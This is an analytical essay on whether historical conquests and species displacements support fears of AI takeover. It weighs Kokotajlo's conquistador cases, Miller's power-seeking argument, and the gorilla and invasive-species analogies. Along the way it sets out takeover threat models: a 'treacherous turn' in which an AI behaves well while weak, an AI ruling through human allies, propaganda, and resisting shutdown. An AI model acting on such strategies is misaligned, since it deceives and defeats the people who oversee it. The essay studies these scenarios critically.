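# Historical cases of stronger groups displacing weaker ones, and whether they support fears about advanced AI

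## What is being compared, and what the comparison is meant to prove

Many people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue from history. A few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, a British trading company came to rule India, and humans have driven other species from their habitats. These are cases of displacement, in which one group loses its land, resources, political control or existence to another group that takes its place. The fear is that AI systems could one day displace humanity too. In this analogy, the conquest of Mexico is a source case, the known event being reasoned from, and advanced AI is the target case, the unknown one being reasoned about.

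Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) asks the reader to picture an Aztec soldier who sees a big boat on the horizon. The boat carries guns, but nothing in the soldier's experience suggests that a stick can kill whomever a stranger points it at, and the soldier would probably take the idea for fantasy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans facing a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be in the same position, and that being unable to name the weapon in advance should not reassure us.

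For readers who find this too convenient, Yudkowsky and Soares then set the guns aside and turn to what known science already permits. Algae a few microns across run on sunlight and copy themselves within hours. Commercial laboratories will synthesise a DNA sequence and post it to whoever pays. The Aztecs are therefore only part of their case that humans would lose, used to answer the objection that a danger nobody can describe is not a real danger. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, explains that writers turn to comparisons here because a human cannot give examples of options that no human could have thought of. He asks instead how ants might have tried to make humans serve ants' interests.

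### From Butler to Davos

The comparison is older than computers. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the writer Samuel Butler sent *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. Butler drew the comparison from the animal kingdom, arguing that machines were developing far faster than plants or animals ever had, that humans were breeding them, and that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race." The future he predicted was fairly mild. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably live better for it, because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. This dependence would be complete only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. Butler ended the letter by calling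 for every machine to be destroyed at once, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how much of the letter he meant.

The physicist Stephen Hawking's well-known comparison with Columbus was about aliens, not AI. In a 2010 documentary series, Hawking said that a visit from aliens would go much as Columbus's landing in America went, which "didn't turn out very well for the Native Americans", according to Live Science's *Stephen Hawking's Most Intriguing Quotes on Aliens, Women and the Future*. Hawking suggested that visitors advanced enough to reach Earth might be nomads looking for planets to colonise, and repeated the comparison in 2016, according to National Geographic (2018). The warning about AI came in December 2014, when Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Skeptic magazine set the two remarks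 side by side, and a reader could easily conclude from this that Hawking had compared AI with Columbus.

By 2026 other writers were making that comparison outright. *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026), by the economist and blogger Noah Smith, begins with a bite from a pet rabbit. A tiger would have killed the owner, which is why people mostly keep pets weaker than themselves. Smith thinks that with AI, humans will spend the rest of their lives "sleeping next to a tiger". He regards the European settlement of North America as the best precedent for humanity's position, and attributes the outcome to the gap between whole systems rather than to individual cleverness. Europeans had writing, companies, shipbuilding, advanced metallurgy and bureaucracies. Native Americans quickly learned to use guns and horses but could not match the rest. They did not die out,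 and millions live in North America today, but they lost control of their own future. Smith thinks humanity will very probably lose control of its future too. Huxiu's *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), a Chinese article on the coming "disempowerment" of humanity, retells the historical part of his argument.

The same history can serve different purposes. Douthat (2026), in *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, compares people today to Europeans of the early 1500s, who knew that Columbus had found something but could not tell what it meant. That comparison is about uncertainty and does not depend on a fear of displacement. At the World Economic Forum's 2026 meeting in Davos, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the legend of Vortigern, a British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies. According to TeamDay's summary of the talk, *Yuval Noah Harari*, the mercenaries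 fought well and then noticed how rich and weak the country was. Here the danger comes from hired help rather than from uninvited arrivals. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares people to squirrels, which could not describe how humans might kill them all because they have no concept of guns or traps.

### The argument and its terms

Without the boats and the squirrels, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

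1. More capable groups have displaced less capable ones.
2. AI systems may become more capable than humanity.
3. The features that drove past displacement will be present between AI systems and humans.
4. So AI systems may displace humanity.

Capability is the power to get results across many kinds of task, through knowledge, planning, technology or organisation. The argument uses this word rather than the narrower "intelligence" because Smith's settlers won without being cleverer than the people they met. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* lists the abilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has in mind for advanced AI: designing better AI, breaking into software across the world, manipulating people, making money fast, planning better than any human and developing cheap weapons strong enough to beat human armies.

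The second premise is a forecast. MIRI's *The Problem* supports it partly by citing the leading AI companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a human can do. Critics reply that having a goal doesn't show it will be met. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, objects that Yudkowsky takes superintelligence for granted and never shows how anyone will build it. deBoer, in *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, similarly objects that Douthat's analogy depends on projecting AI's future. This objection is now much weaker. In February 2026 Smith cited gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and hard open problems that AI had solved on its own, and by September Huxiu was adding problems of the rank of the Millennium Prize Problems, the most famous in mathematics. Proving theorems is still some way from running an army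 or a power grid, but the premise is hard to reject because it is worded with "may".

The third premise is harder to assess because it depends on which features caused the past displacements, and historians disagree about that. One candidate is a conflict over goals. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects. Greater capability does not by itself produce such a conflict, so anyone who makes the argument has to show where it would come from. The conflict need not involve ill will. Yudkowsky's usual illustration, which Newport quotes, is a builder who has nothing against ants but wants the site of their heap and puts a skyscraper there.

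"AI takeover" is a narrower term than displacement. It means an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans can no longer reverse it. The term covers an uprising as well as a much less visible loss of control. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, a collection of experts' forecasts, imagines either a sudden revolution or humans losing control of the world without noticing and then dwindling over a generation.

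### Five things that "displacement" can mean

People who use the analogy often have different losses in mind. "Displacement" can refer to at least five kinds of loss, and some are far worse than others.

- Extinction, where the weaker group ceases to exist. This is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. On the book's website, in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they describe the most likely result of rushing into smarter-than-human AI: it consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process.
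- Expulsion, where the group survives on other, usually worse, land. This is the fear that fits AI least well. A people driven off the plains can live in the hills, but if AI systems took over the land and energy of the whole planet, humans would have nowhere to go, and expulsion would shade into extinction.
- Forced labour. This was Butler's fear, with more people every day "bound down as slaves" to tend the machines. It makes sense only while machines need human hands.
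- Loss of self-rule, where people stay alive and stay put while someone else makes the decisions that matter. Smith's fear is of this kind. In Huxiu's retelling, a network of autonomous AI agents ends up deciding how most of the planet's resources are used, and humans own only as much as the agents allow. Any AI takeover involves at least this much.
- Loss of market share, where a group keeps its land and its laws but customers and employers turn to a competitor. Fears about jobs belong here.

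Smith offers a comparison for people who consider only the last of these. In Huxiu's version, he writes that asking whether AI will take one's job is like a Sioux in 1840 asking whether the settlers will take his bison. They will, but they have come to build a new civilisation and economy on the land where the bison graze. The opposite mistake is to treat evidence that machines are taking over markets as evidence that humans will go extinct. Such evidence is plentiful, but very little of it bears on extinction.

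A historical case supports, at most, a fear of the outcome it actually had. Native Americans lost self-rule but survived as peoples, so their history is a stronger precedent for what Smith predicts than for the extinction Yudkowsky and Soares predict. The fall of the Aztec empire can illustrate defeat by unfamiliar means, but the step from defeat to extinction needs a separate argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares base on the AI's demand for resources. In his letter, Butler expected the milder outcome, in which machines keep humans alive and well, because machines could not reproduce without them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to build factories that copy themselves, which would remove Butler's reason for optimism.

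### "It can happen" and "it usually happens"

If someone leaves a bicycle unlocked outside a station and finds it gone that evening, the theft proves that an unlocked bicycle can disappear. This is an existence claim, and one true example settles it. That an unlocked bicycle will probably disappear is a frequency claim, and settling it requires counting the unlocked bicycles that were still there in the evening. Their owners have nothing to report, so a person who judges by stories will overestimate how common theft is.

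The argument's first premise can be read as a claim that small forces have sometimes conquered much larger societies, or as a claim about how often stronger groups displace weaker ones. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, written by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in 2020, makes the first claim, that such conquests have occasionally happened. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about frequency. Their best guess is that a superintelligence would attack with technology its victims did not think possible, which they write "has usually happened when groups with different levels of technological capabilities meet". They illustrate this with the Aztecs facing guns and a hypothetical cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Read strictly, their sentence is about how often the weaker side is surprised and leaves open how often it loses its country, though many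 readers will take it to mean both.

The existence claim is modest, but it answers the objection that a small or unfamiliar party could never overcome a large and established one. If a loss would be irreversible, a real possibility of it may be reason enough to take some precautions. How many depends on how likely the loss is, so the frequency claim still matters. Past conquests support even the existence claim about AI only if AI systems resemble the conquerors in the ways that made conquest possible. The third premise has to establish that resemblance.

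*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each opinion into a chain of premises, then compared pairs of optimists and pessimists. On existential risk, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes and 26% concerned forecasts. Only 19% concerned facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. One podcast's guest list is a narrow sample, and the study did not test the argument from history. Still, the pattern suggests that people will disagree less about whether Cortés took Mexico than about the second and third premises. The study's catalogue of optimists' views includes a reply to each of these premises. The first reply is that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence, and the second is that AI lacks the drives that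 would motivate it to do such harm, because it is designed rather than evolved.

Optimists also argue from history, and they tend to make frequency claims. On jobs, several guests in the study reasoned that new work has replaced lost work in the past and will do so again. On existential risk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history. Koçak and colleagues contrast this with Yampolskiy's view that an existential failure allows no second chance, so a record of eventual recovery gives little reassurance. As with the unlocked bicycles, testing LeCun's generalisation would also require a count, in this case of the breakthroughs whose countermeasures came too late for the people they harmed.

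## The view that a small force with a modest advantage can take over

Kokotajlo wrote about the conquistadors to answer an argument that AI takeover is very unlikely. The argument starts from the plausible premise that anyone who wants to rule the world needs more power than everyone else combined. A new AI in a laboratory has hardly any money and no soldiers. To take over, it would have to start with the power of a country like the United States or China, or else grow much faster than the rest of the world for some time. Neither seems likely when many laboratories are making progress at once. Kokotajlo attributes this claim to Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In one version, which he calls "the China argument", China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be vastly more capable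 than any person to do so.

In his first reply, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted most of the argument's premises. He assumed, as Christiano expected, that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He then asked whether one AI project could still gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world if it chose to. In his model, each project can use its own secret discoveries plus everything that anyone has published. Suppose one project makes 12 discoveries a year, nine rivals make 10 each, and nobody publishes. The rivals make 90 in total, but each can use only its own 10, so the leader gains two discoveries a year on every rival even though it makes far fewer than they do combined.

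Kokotajlo judged that a great power with a 30-year lead in the industrial era could have conquered everyone else. If advanced AI sped up progress, he thought a lead of four months to three years would be enough, and he put the chance of some project getting such a lead at 30% or more. A weakness of this argument is that rivals can pool what they know, though he thought this would be harder in AI research than in trade. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed", and published an improved version.

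The conquistador argument, from February 2020, is based on cases in which people conquered empires while holding only a tiny fraction of the region's power. It doesn't require a 30-year lead or a model of innovation.

### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He had no legal authority for a conquest, and he destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of more than 200,000. On the march inland, Cortés fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought him with a large army and then joined him.

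The emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan. Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and governed through him for some months. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent about 900 men to arrest Cortés, who left a garrison in the capital and marched to the coast. With fewer than 500 men, he beat the new arrivals in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. While he was away, the garrison massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against it. Cortés returned and was besieged with the garrison. Moctezuma died, and on the night of 30 June the Spaniards fought their way out, losing at least 800 men and about 4,000 of their Tlaxcalan allies.

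Tlaxcala took in the survivors. Over the following months Cortés built a coalition against Tenochtitlan while smallpox killed people on both sides. Some city-states joined him, others stayed loyal to the Aztecs or tried to stay neutral, and a few joined and then left. For the final assault, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats built for the lake, and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 canoes. The city fell in August to an army that was roughly 1% Spanish. Spain later broke its treaties with the allies and ruled them too.

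In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had struck the empire, and its emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war. Atahualpa agreed to meet Pizarro at Cajamarca because Pizarro promised that he came in peace. On 16 November the Spaniards ambushed the emperor's unarmed attendants, killed two or three thousand of them and captured Atahualpa without losing a soldier. The Inca army outside the town retreated. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months before killing him.

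The Spaniards took the capital, Cusco, a year after the ambush. They still numbered only about 300, but they had more than 40,000 local allies. They ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. In 1536 he rebelled, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cusco for ten months before giving up. The conquerors also fought a civil war among themselves, and Spain gained complete control only in 1572.

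Afonso de Albuquerque wanted ports rather than an empire, and in 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan to seize those that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, which then carried most of the world's trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He got more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro did, but no plague or civil war helped him. In 1510 he took Goa, in India, then lost it and took it again with fewer than 1,700 Portuguese. In 1511 he captured Malacca, which controlled the sea route to China, with about 1,500 Portuguese and 800 Chinese and Indian auxiliaries. The city had some 20,000 defenders and far more guns than he did.

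Afonso's plan was still incomplete in 1513, although Kokotajlo writes in the AI Impacts post that it was complete by then. In March of that year Afonso failed to capture Aden, which controls the entrance to the Red Sea and was one of the places he most wanted. Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, did not come under lasting Portuguese control until 1515. Still, a small kingdom on the edge of Europe had taken several of the most valuable ports in Asia within a few years. Kokotajlo answers the charge of cherry-picking partly by pointing out that he had not heard of Afonso until the day he began writing. He had guessed from the other two cases that a third such conqueror must exist, and went looking for one.

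### What the conquerors lacked

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, despite few resources, only a modest advantage, little local knowledge and no unity. He takes each handicap to show that an AI could take over without something people assume it would need.

Cortés landed with about a thousandth of the troops that Tenochtitlan could raise. Spain and Portugal sent some reinforcements, but neither committed anything near its full strength to these wars, so Kokotajlo describes the conquests as cases of non-state groups beating states. The conquistadors made up the difference by recruiting, and it probably helped that they claimed to speak for a powerful king. In Cortés's case this was largely a bluff, since the troops on their way were coming to arrest him. Kokotajlo infers that we should picture a war between two groups of humans,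 one of them advised by AI, rather than a war of humans against robots. In his scenario, the advised group wins, and by the end its AI advisers are the real rulers, using the people who obey them to suppress those who don't.

In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo turned this into a general model. He described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". People tend to obey whoever they expect others to obey, so a newcomer who looks like the winner can gain followers without fighting them. Each victory also brings allies for the next battle.

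A conqueror need not start out stronger than everyone else combined. In an invented example with ten factions, one has a strength of 11 and the other nine have 10 each. The strongest would lose to the other nine together, whose strength totals 90, but it can fight them one at a time. If half of each loser's strength joins the winner, then after six victories it has a strength of 41, and the three remaining factions have 30 between them. The example ignores the winner's own losses and, more importantly, assumes that the others fail to unite while they still can. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the same assumption. The Aztecs' neighbours had old grievances against them and saw an alliance with Cortés as a chance to settle them. People today also have plenty of grievances against each other, but it is much less clear that they would accept an AI as an ally against their neighbours.

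The conquerors' technological advantage was also modest compared with the nanotechnology that some people worry about. According to Kokotajlo, the Spaniards' hand-held guns took two minutes to reload, and most of the fighting was with swords. Historians disagree about how large the technological gap was, but several hundred armoured Spaniards died in one night in 1520. Kokotajlo thinks the rest of the Spaniards' advantage came from strategic and diplomatic skill. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better.

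Kokotajlo's guess is that experience made the difference, since the Spaniards had been through encounters of this kind before and the people they met had not. He tested this by writing down predictions, with probabilities, before he read a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history, and he reported the results in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing about the fall of the Aztecs. The evidence on the Aztecs was more mixed. They gathered intelligence on Cortés from the moment he arrived, and Kokotajlo could not decide whether their diplomatic mistakes were unreasonable. The test is weak because it relied on a single old book and he graded his own predictions, but he did record the results that went against him.

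Kokotajlo infers from the conquerors' modest advantage that an AI might take over without any new physical technology. Better software for flying military drones, aiming missile defences, attacking computer networks, analysing intelligence and spreading propaganda could be enough. The AI would not need unlimited powers of persuasion, only to be as far ahead of its opponents in cunning as Cortés was of his. In this respect Kokotajlo's argument assumes less than that of Yudkowsky and Soares, which involves weapons no one has yet imagined.

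Kokotajlo adds that if the Spaniards had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is stronger, because a smaller advantage was enough. This follows only if nothing else explains their success. Several readers objected that disease does, and if they are right, the conquests are poor evidence for what an AI could do with clever software. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then removed the limit after reading three history books.

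Cortés also started with little knowledge of the Aztecs. Europeans had known of the Americas for less than thirty years when he set out, following rumours of a rich empire. Two years later he ruled it. Kokotajlo compares him with an AI that has broken out of its training environment knowing only a few general facts about its makers, and argues that it could still be dangerous if it learned quickly. This handicap now looks like the least relevant of the four, because developers train current systems on an enormous amount of human writing. An AI that attempted a takeover would know far more about people than Cortés knew about the Aztecs, and people would know less about the AI than it knew about them.

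Finally, the conquerors repeatedly fought each other. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army, Pizarro's men fought a civil war, and Afonso captured Malacca against a rival's orders and was later demoted through the efforts of political enemies at home. Kokotajlo concludes that AI systems could conquer the world even while competing fiercely with each other.

This is the weakest of his inferences. He asks why no local ruler managed to exploit the Spaniards' feuds as the Spaniards exploited local ones. He answers that cunning was part of it but that the explanation is "mostly other things". He doesn't say what these were, beyond presuming that the Spaniards were united where it mattered. Unless we know what united them, we can't tell whether competing AI systems would have it too.

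The economist James D. Miller drew a more hopeful lesson from the same feuds in *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* (2024). Cortés attacked when he did partly because he feared another European would get there first, and the Aztecs could have beaten him with slightly different luck. A group of AI systems that feared its rivals might likewise strike before it was strong enough, and humans might then defeat the first AI systems to attack. Miller also thought human resistance could play the different factions off against each other.

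### Cooperating until it stops paying

Early in both American conquests, a ruler agreed to meet the Spaniards and became their prisoner. Kokotajlo regards Cortés and Pizarro, though not Afonso, as precedents for what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". A misaligned AI would have good reason to behave well while it was weak, because its makers could still shut it down or retrain it. It would lose that reason once nobody could stop it.

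A newcomer's good behaviour while it is weak reveals very little about its intentions. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that an AI is misaligned. If a misaligned AI and a benign one would both cooperate while they were weak, a year of cooperation should leave the estimate at 20%. Atahualpa had the same problem at Cajamarca, because Pizarro promised peace, as an honest envoy would have. This reasoning holds only if a misaligned AI never slips up and always judges its own strength correctly. Cortés misjudged his strength badly enough to lose most of his men in 1520.

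Kokotajlo thinks the Incas would have avoided three mistakes if they had known what happened in Mexico. They let Pizarro past their forts, walked unarmed into his ambush, and kept obeying their captured emperor when the Spaniards were plainly stalling for time. In his 2024 essay, Miller applies the hostage-taking directly to AI, imagining a system that seizes a summit of world leaders and forces them to surrender. This seems less convincing than the general point about trust. Capturing Atahualpa worked because his subjects kept obeying him, whereas a modern government would probably replace a captured leader within hours.

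The broken treaties also raise the question of what happens to people who help a conqueror. According to Kokotajlo, the Spaniards honoured their agreements with local allies while they needed them, then took control of the whole region. Miller wrote in 2024 that the Spaniards gave their allies substantial long-term benefits, and that an AI might keep its promises to humans to protect its reputation. Both accounts have some support. The Tlaxcalans had a favoured status under Spanish rule and were treated better than other peoples, but Spain still ruled them. People who sided with an AI might likewise do better than those who opposed it but still lose their self-rule.

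It can also be hard to tell when a takeover has happened. One reader objected that Spain did not control most people in its new territories until much later. Kokotajlo replied that the "window of opportunity" for resistance is what matters. If a people can no longer throw out an invader, the invader has already won, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. But it is much easier to tell when the window closed in hindsight. Manco Inca evidently thought it was still open in 1536, and nobody can be certain he was wrong.

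Kokotajlo's main worry has since moved away from small forces. According to Lawfare, he is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2027* is the group's best-known scenario, and *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* describes the future he now expects by default. In that future, superintelligent systems build an economy run by robots, because whoever does this first gains huge economic and military advantages. The AI then takes over and humans go extinct, since it can pursue its goals better without them. He puts the chance of a better outcome at about 25–30%. This forecast doesn't depend on the Cortés precedent, because an AI with its own industrial base would not be short of resources. The conquistadors are relevant to the case where an AI tries to take over earlier, with far fewer resources.

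### Miller's broader claim

By 2026 Miller was claiming much more than he had two years earlier. He now argued that when a much smarter and better organised agent enters a domain, it typically rebuilds it to suit itself and locks in a system that the earlier occupants can't undo. Human preferences would stop counting simply because humans could no longer enforce them. Miller also gave a reason why an AI would seek control, which the conquistador post takes for granted. An AI built to cure cancer and one built to calculate digits of pi would both need computing power, energy and protection from being switched off, so both would have a reason to seek control, whatever their makers had asked for.

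One of Miller's examples is the Norman conquest of England. The Normans had armoured cavalry that fought in tight formation, disciplined infantry, stone castles and a feudal system that reliably produced trained warriors. At Hastings in 1066, a few thousand Normans and their allies defeated the army of a richer and more populous kingdom. Miller is most interested in how they then reorganised landholding, the law and church appointments so that power ran through their own networks. The native elite lost most of its influence. This fits the idea of rebuilding a society better than the early years of the conquest of Mexico do, when the Spaniards left much of the existing tribute and labour system in place. Most English people stayed where they were, though, and the loss of land and office fell mainly on the old ruling class.

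The Bolsheviks, who seized power in Russia in October 1917, were a small, disciplined party facing a larger but divided opposition. They had no technological advantage over their rivals and did not come from abroad. In Petrograd, then the capital, they took over telephone exchanges, bridges, railway stations and government buildings while their newspapers and agitators presented the takeover as the will of the workers. They had completed the takeover before the other parties could respond. Miller thinks an AI with influence over communications and logistics would be in a similar position but with far better propaganda, which it could tailor to each person's psychology.

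The Bolshevik seizure of power is a useful addition to Kokotajlo's cases because the decisive advantage was coordination alone, which software might plausibly have before it has anything like an army. But after taking the telephone exchanges, the Bolsheviks had to fight a civil war for several years to keep what they had seized, and the state they built collapsed in 1991. The case is therefore an awkward example of a system that nobody can undo.

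Kokotajlo and Miller differ mainly in how strong a claim they make. Kokotajlo claims only that small forces "occasionally" conquer large regions. Miller claims that stronger parties "typically" remake the world around them, but he supports this claim about frequency only with a long list of successes. The list runs from the Manchus and the East India Company, which both gained power partly through bargains with local elites, to Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI in 2023, five days after the board dismissed him. It also includes Napoleon, who lost his empire to a coalition of enemies, and Julius Caesar, whom a group of senators killed. Miller takes these cases as evidence of how much effort it takes to stop a more capable strategist, but they are also evidence that people sometimes manage it.

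Miller also expects the gap between AI and humans to be far larger than the one between Cortés and the Aztecs. If he is right, human defeat is more likely than the conquests alone would suggest. But then we can learn little about AI from the Normans and the Bolsheviks, because they were only slightly more capable than the people they beat. The only precedent he gives for such a large gap is the one between humans and other animals.

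## The view that the closest precedent is one species displacing another

Cortés and Moctezuma had the same kind of brain and much the same needs, which limited how badly the conquest of Mexico could go for the conquered. The Spaniards wanted workers, taxpayers and converts, so they had reasons to keep people alive, even though epidemics and forced labour killed a great many. The people they ruled could learn Spanish, ride horses and sue in Spanish courts. An AI might share neither the mental limits nor the needs of the people it displaced. If so, such conquests are too mild a precedent, and humans' treatment of other species is a better one.

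### Gorillas and chimpanzees

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, calls this "the gorilla problem". As the Taipei Times (2024) retells it, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human line by chance about 10 million years ago, and humans turned out weaker than gorillas but far cleverer. The NZ Herald quotes Russell as saying that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

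Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, reduces the argument to three steps. First, intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species. Second, humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence. Third, humans will then have to keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do.

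An AI would not have to beat people at everything to displace them. In Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell points out that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than humans and can recall 20-digit numbers. The best-known experiments used only nine numerals, but either way, chimpanzees can't use their memory to stop humans from driving them extinct.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more careful version of this view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He begins with things no other species could have made, such as Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider. He credits them to abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and cooperating, which people exercise through the culture and technology they inherit. People are also agents, meaning that they pursue objectives using a model of how the world works. Carlsmith calls this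 combination intelligent agency and regards it as an extremely powerful force for changing the world. He thinks that building agents with much more of it than humans have is "playing with fire".

He also gives a reason to expect a large gap. A human brain must fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. A computer's clock can tick about ten million times faster, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These figures compare hardware, so they show only that machines need not share biology's limits.

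The argument from chimpanzees is that their fate is in human hands mainly because humans are more intelligent, rather than stronger. If chimpanzees had been able to choose whether to build humans, they should have been very careful, and people should be equally careful about building AI. Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight".

Elon Musk has drawn a milder conclusion from the same animals. According to ifeng's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview broadcast in October 2026, he doubts that humans could control a far more intelligent AI, but thinks it might have little interest in controlling them, just as people generally leave chimpanzees in the forest alone. However, logging, farming, hunting and diseases caught from humans have made chimpanzees an endangered species, even though very few of the people responsible were hostile to them.

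Mountain gorillas have done better, growing from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 now, largely because rangers guard them and vets treat them. This fits Russell's point, since their recovery also depended on what humans decided to do. The comparison therefore supports a fear of losing self-rule more directly than a fear of extinction, because what happens to the weaker party after it loses self-rule depends on what the stronger party wants.

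Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the gorilla comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without showing which abilities would make people helpless. He argues that anyone who uses it should say what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who may resist. This is a fair demand. Lists of dangerous abilities, such as the one in the Cold Takes essay, are attempts to meet it, but the comparison adds nothing to them.

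### Invasive species

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that invasive species "may be a more apt analogy" than predators and prey, because developers design AI systems to do what humans do, which puts them in the same ecological niche as humans. When an invader has large advantages, the native species usually ends up in a smaller role, if it survives at all. A predator, by contrast, needs its prey for food and so has a reason not to hunt it to extinction. The comparison with humans and gorillas is also less close, because the two mostly want different things.

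Britain's squirrels are a well-documented example. Landowners began releasing North American grey squirrels in England in 1876. Britain now has about 2.7 million greys and fewer than 300,000 of the native reds, most of them in Scotland. Greys displaced reds through competition for food and disease rather than fighting. They digest acorns better, live more densely and eat food that reds have stored, so young reds grow less and adults breed less. Greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely harms them and usually kills reds. The virus helped greys much as smallpox helped the Spaniards in Mexico. Ecologists estimate that greys replaced reds roughly twenty times faster where it was present.

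Pizza Ka Yee Chow and colleagues tested grey and red squirrels on food puzzles in 2018. About nine in ten greys solved the harder puzzle, compared with about six in ten reds, but the reds that solved it were quicker. Digestion and disease explain the replacement well enough without any difference in intelligence, so invasions like this one are weak evidence that the cleverer side wins. They do show that a newcomer can displace a resident without meaning to, through an advantage in getting food or surviving disease.

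In ecology, a niche includes what an organism needs to live. AI systems do people's work without needing their food. They do need electricity, land and water, but at present they take a small share of what humans use. Bengio and colleagues therefore have a stronger case about jobs than about survival, unless AI systems grow so numerous that their demand for energy and land crowds out farms and towns. Losing work can still threaten survival. The number of horses collapsed after engines took over their work, even though engines never competed with them for oats.

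Red squirrels have had human help against grey squirrels. On the Welsh island of Anglesey, only about 40 reds were left in the late 1990s. Conservationists then removed the greys, and by 2015 there were about 700 reds. People would have no such outside help against a superintelligence, except conceivably from other AI systems.

### The disappearance of large animals

Bengio and colleagues also cite the mass extinction that humans are now causing unintentionally. A similar extinction may have begun tens of thousands of years ago. Palaeontologists have counted the genera (groups of closely related species) of large mammals, those heavier than about 44 kilograms, that each continent lost in roughly the last 50,000 years.

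| Region | Large-mammal genera lost | Arrival of modern humans |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | nearly nine in ten | at least 50,000 years ago |
| South America | about eight in ten | at least 14,000 years ago |
| North America | about seven in ten | at least 15,000 years ago |
| Northern Eurasia | about a third | about 45,000 years ago, after earlier human species |
| Africa | about a fifth | evolved there |

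Large animals suffered the lowest losses where they had evolved alongside humans and had time to learn to fear them. From the 1960s, the geoscientist Paul Martin argued for the "overkill" theory that hunters had caused the extinctions.

His critics blame the climate. In the Americas, most of the last records of the extinct animals date from the end of the ice age, when temperatures swung sharply and habitats changed. Archaeologists have also found little direct evidence of hunting, with convincing kill sites for only a handful of the lost North American genera and almost none of the Australian ones. Human footprints at White Sands in New Mexico appear to be more than 20,000 years old. If that date is right, people lived alongside mammoths in North America for some ten thousand years, which suggests that hunters did not wipe them out suddenly.

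The climate explanation also has a problem, because many of the same animals had survived earlier ice ages and the warm periods between them. Islands help separate the effects of humans and climate, because people reached many of them long after the ice age ended. Ground sloths survived on Caribbean islands for thousands of years after they had vanished from the American mainland, and disappeared only after people arrived. New Zealand had nine species of moa, a flightless bird, when Polynesians settled there in the thirteenth century, and all nine were extinct within about two hundred years. Humans were almost certainly the main cause of the extinctions on islands. They probably contributed a great deal on the continents too, though climate probably mattered more in some places than in others.

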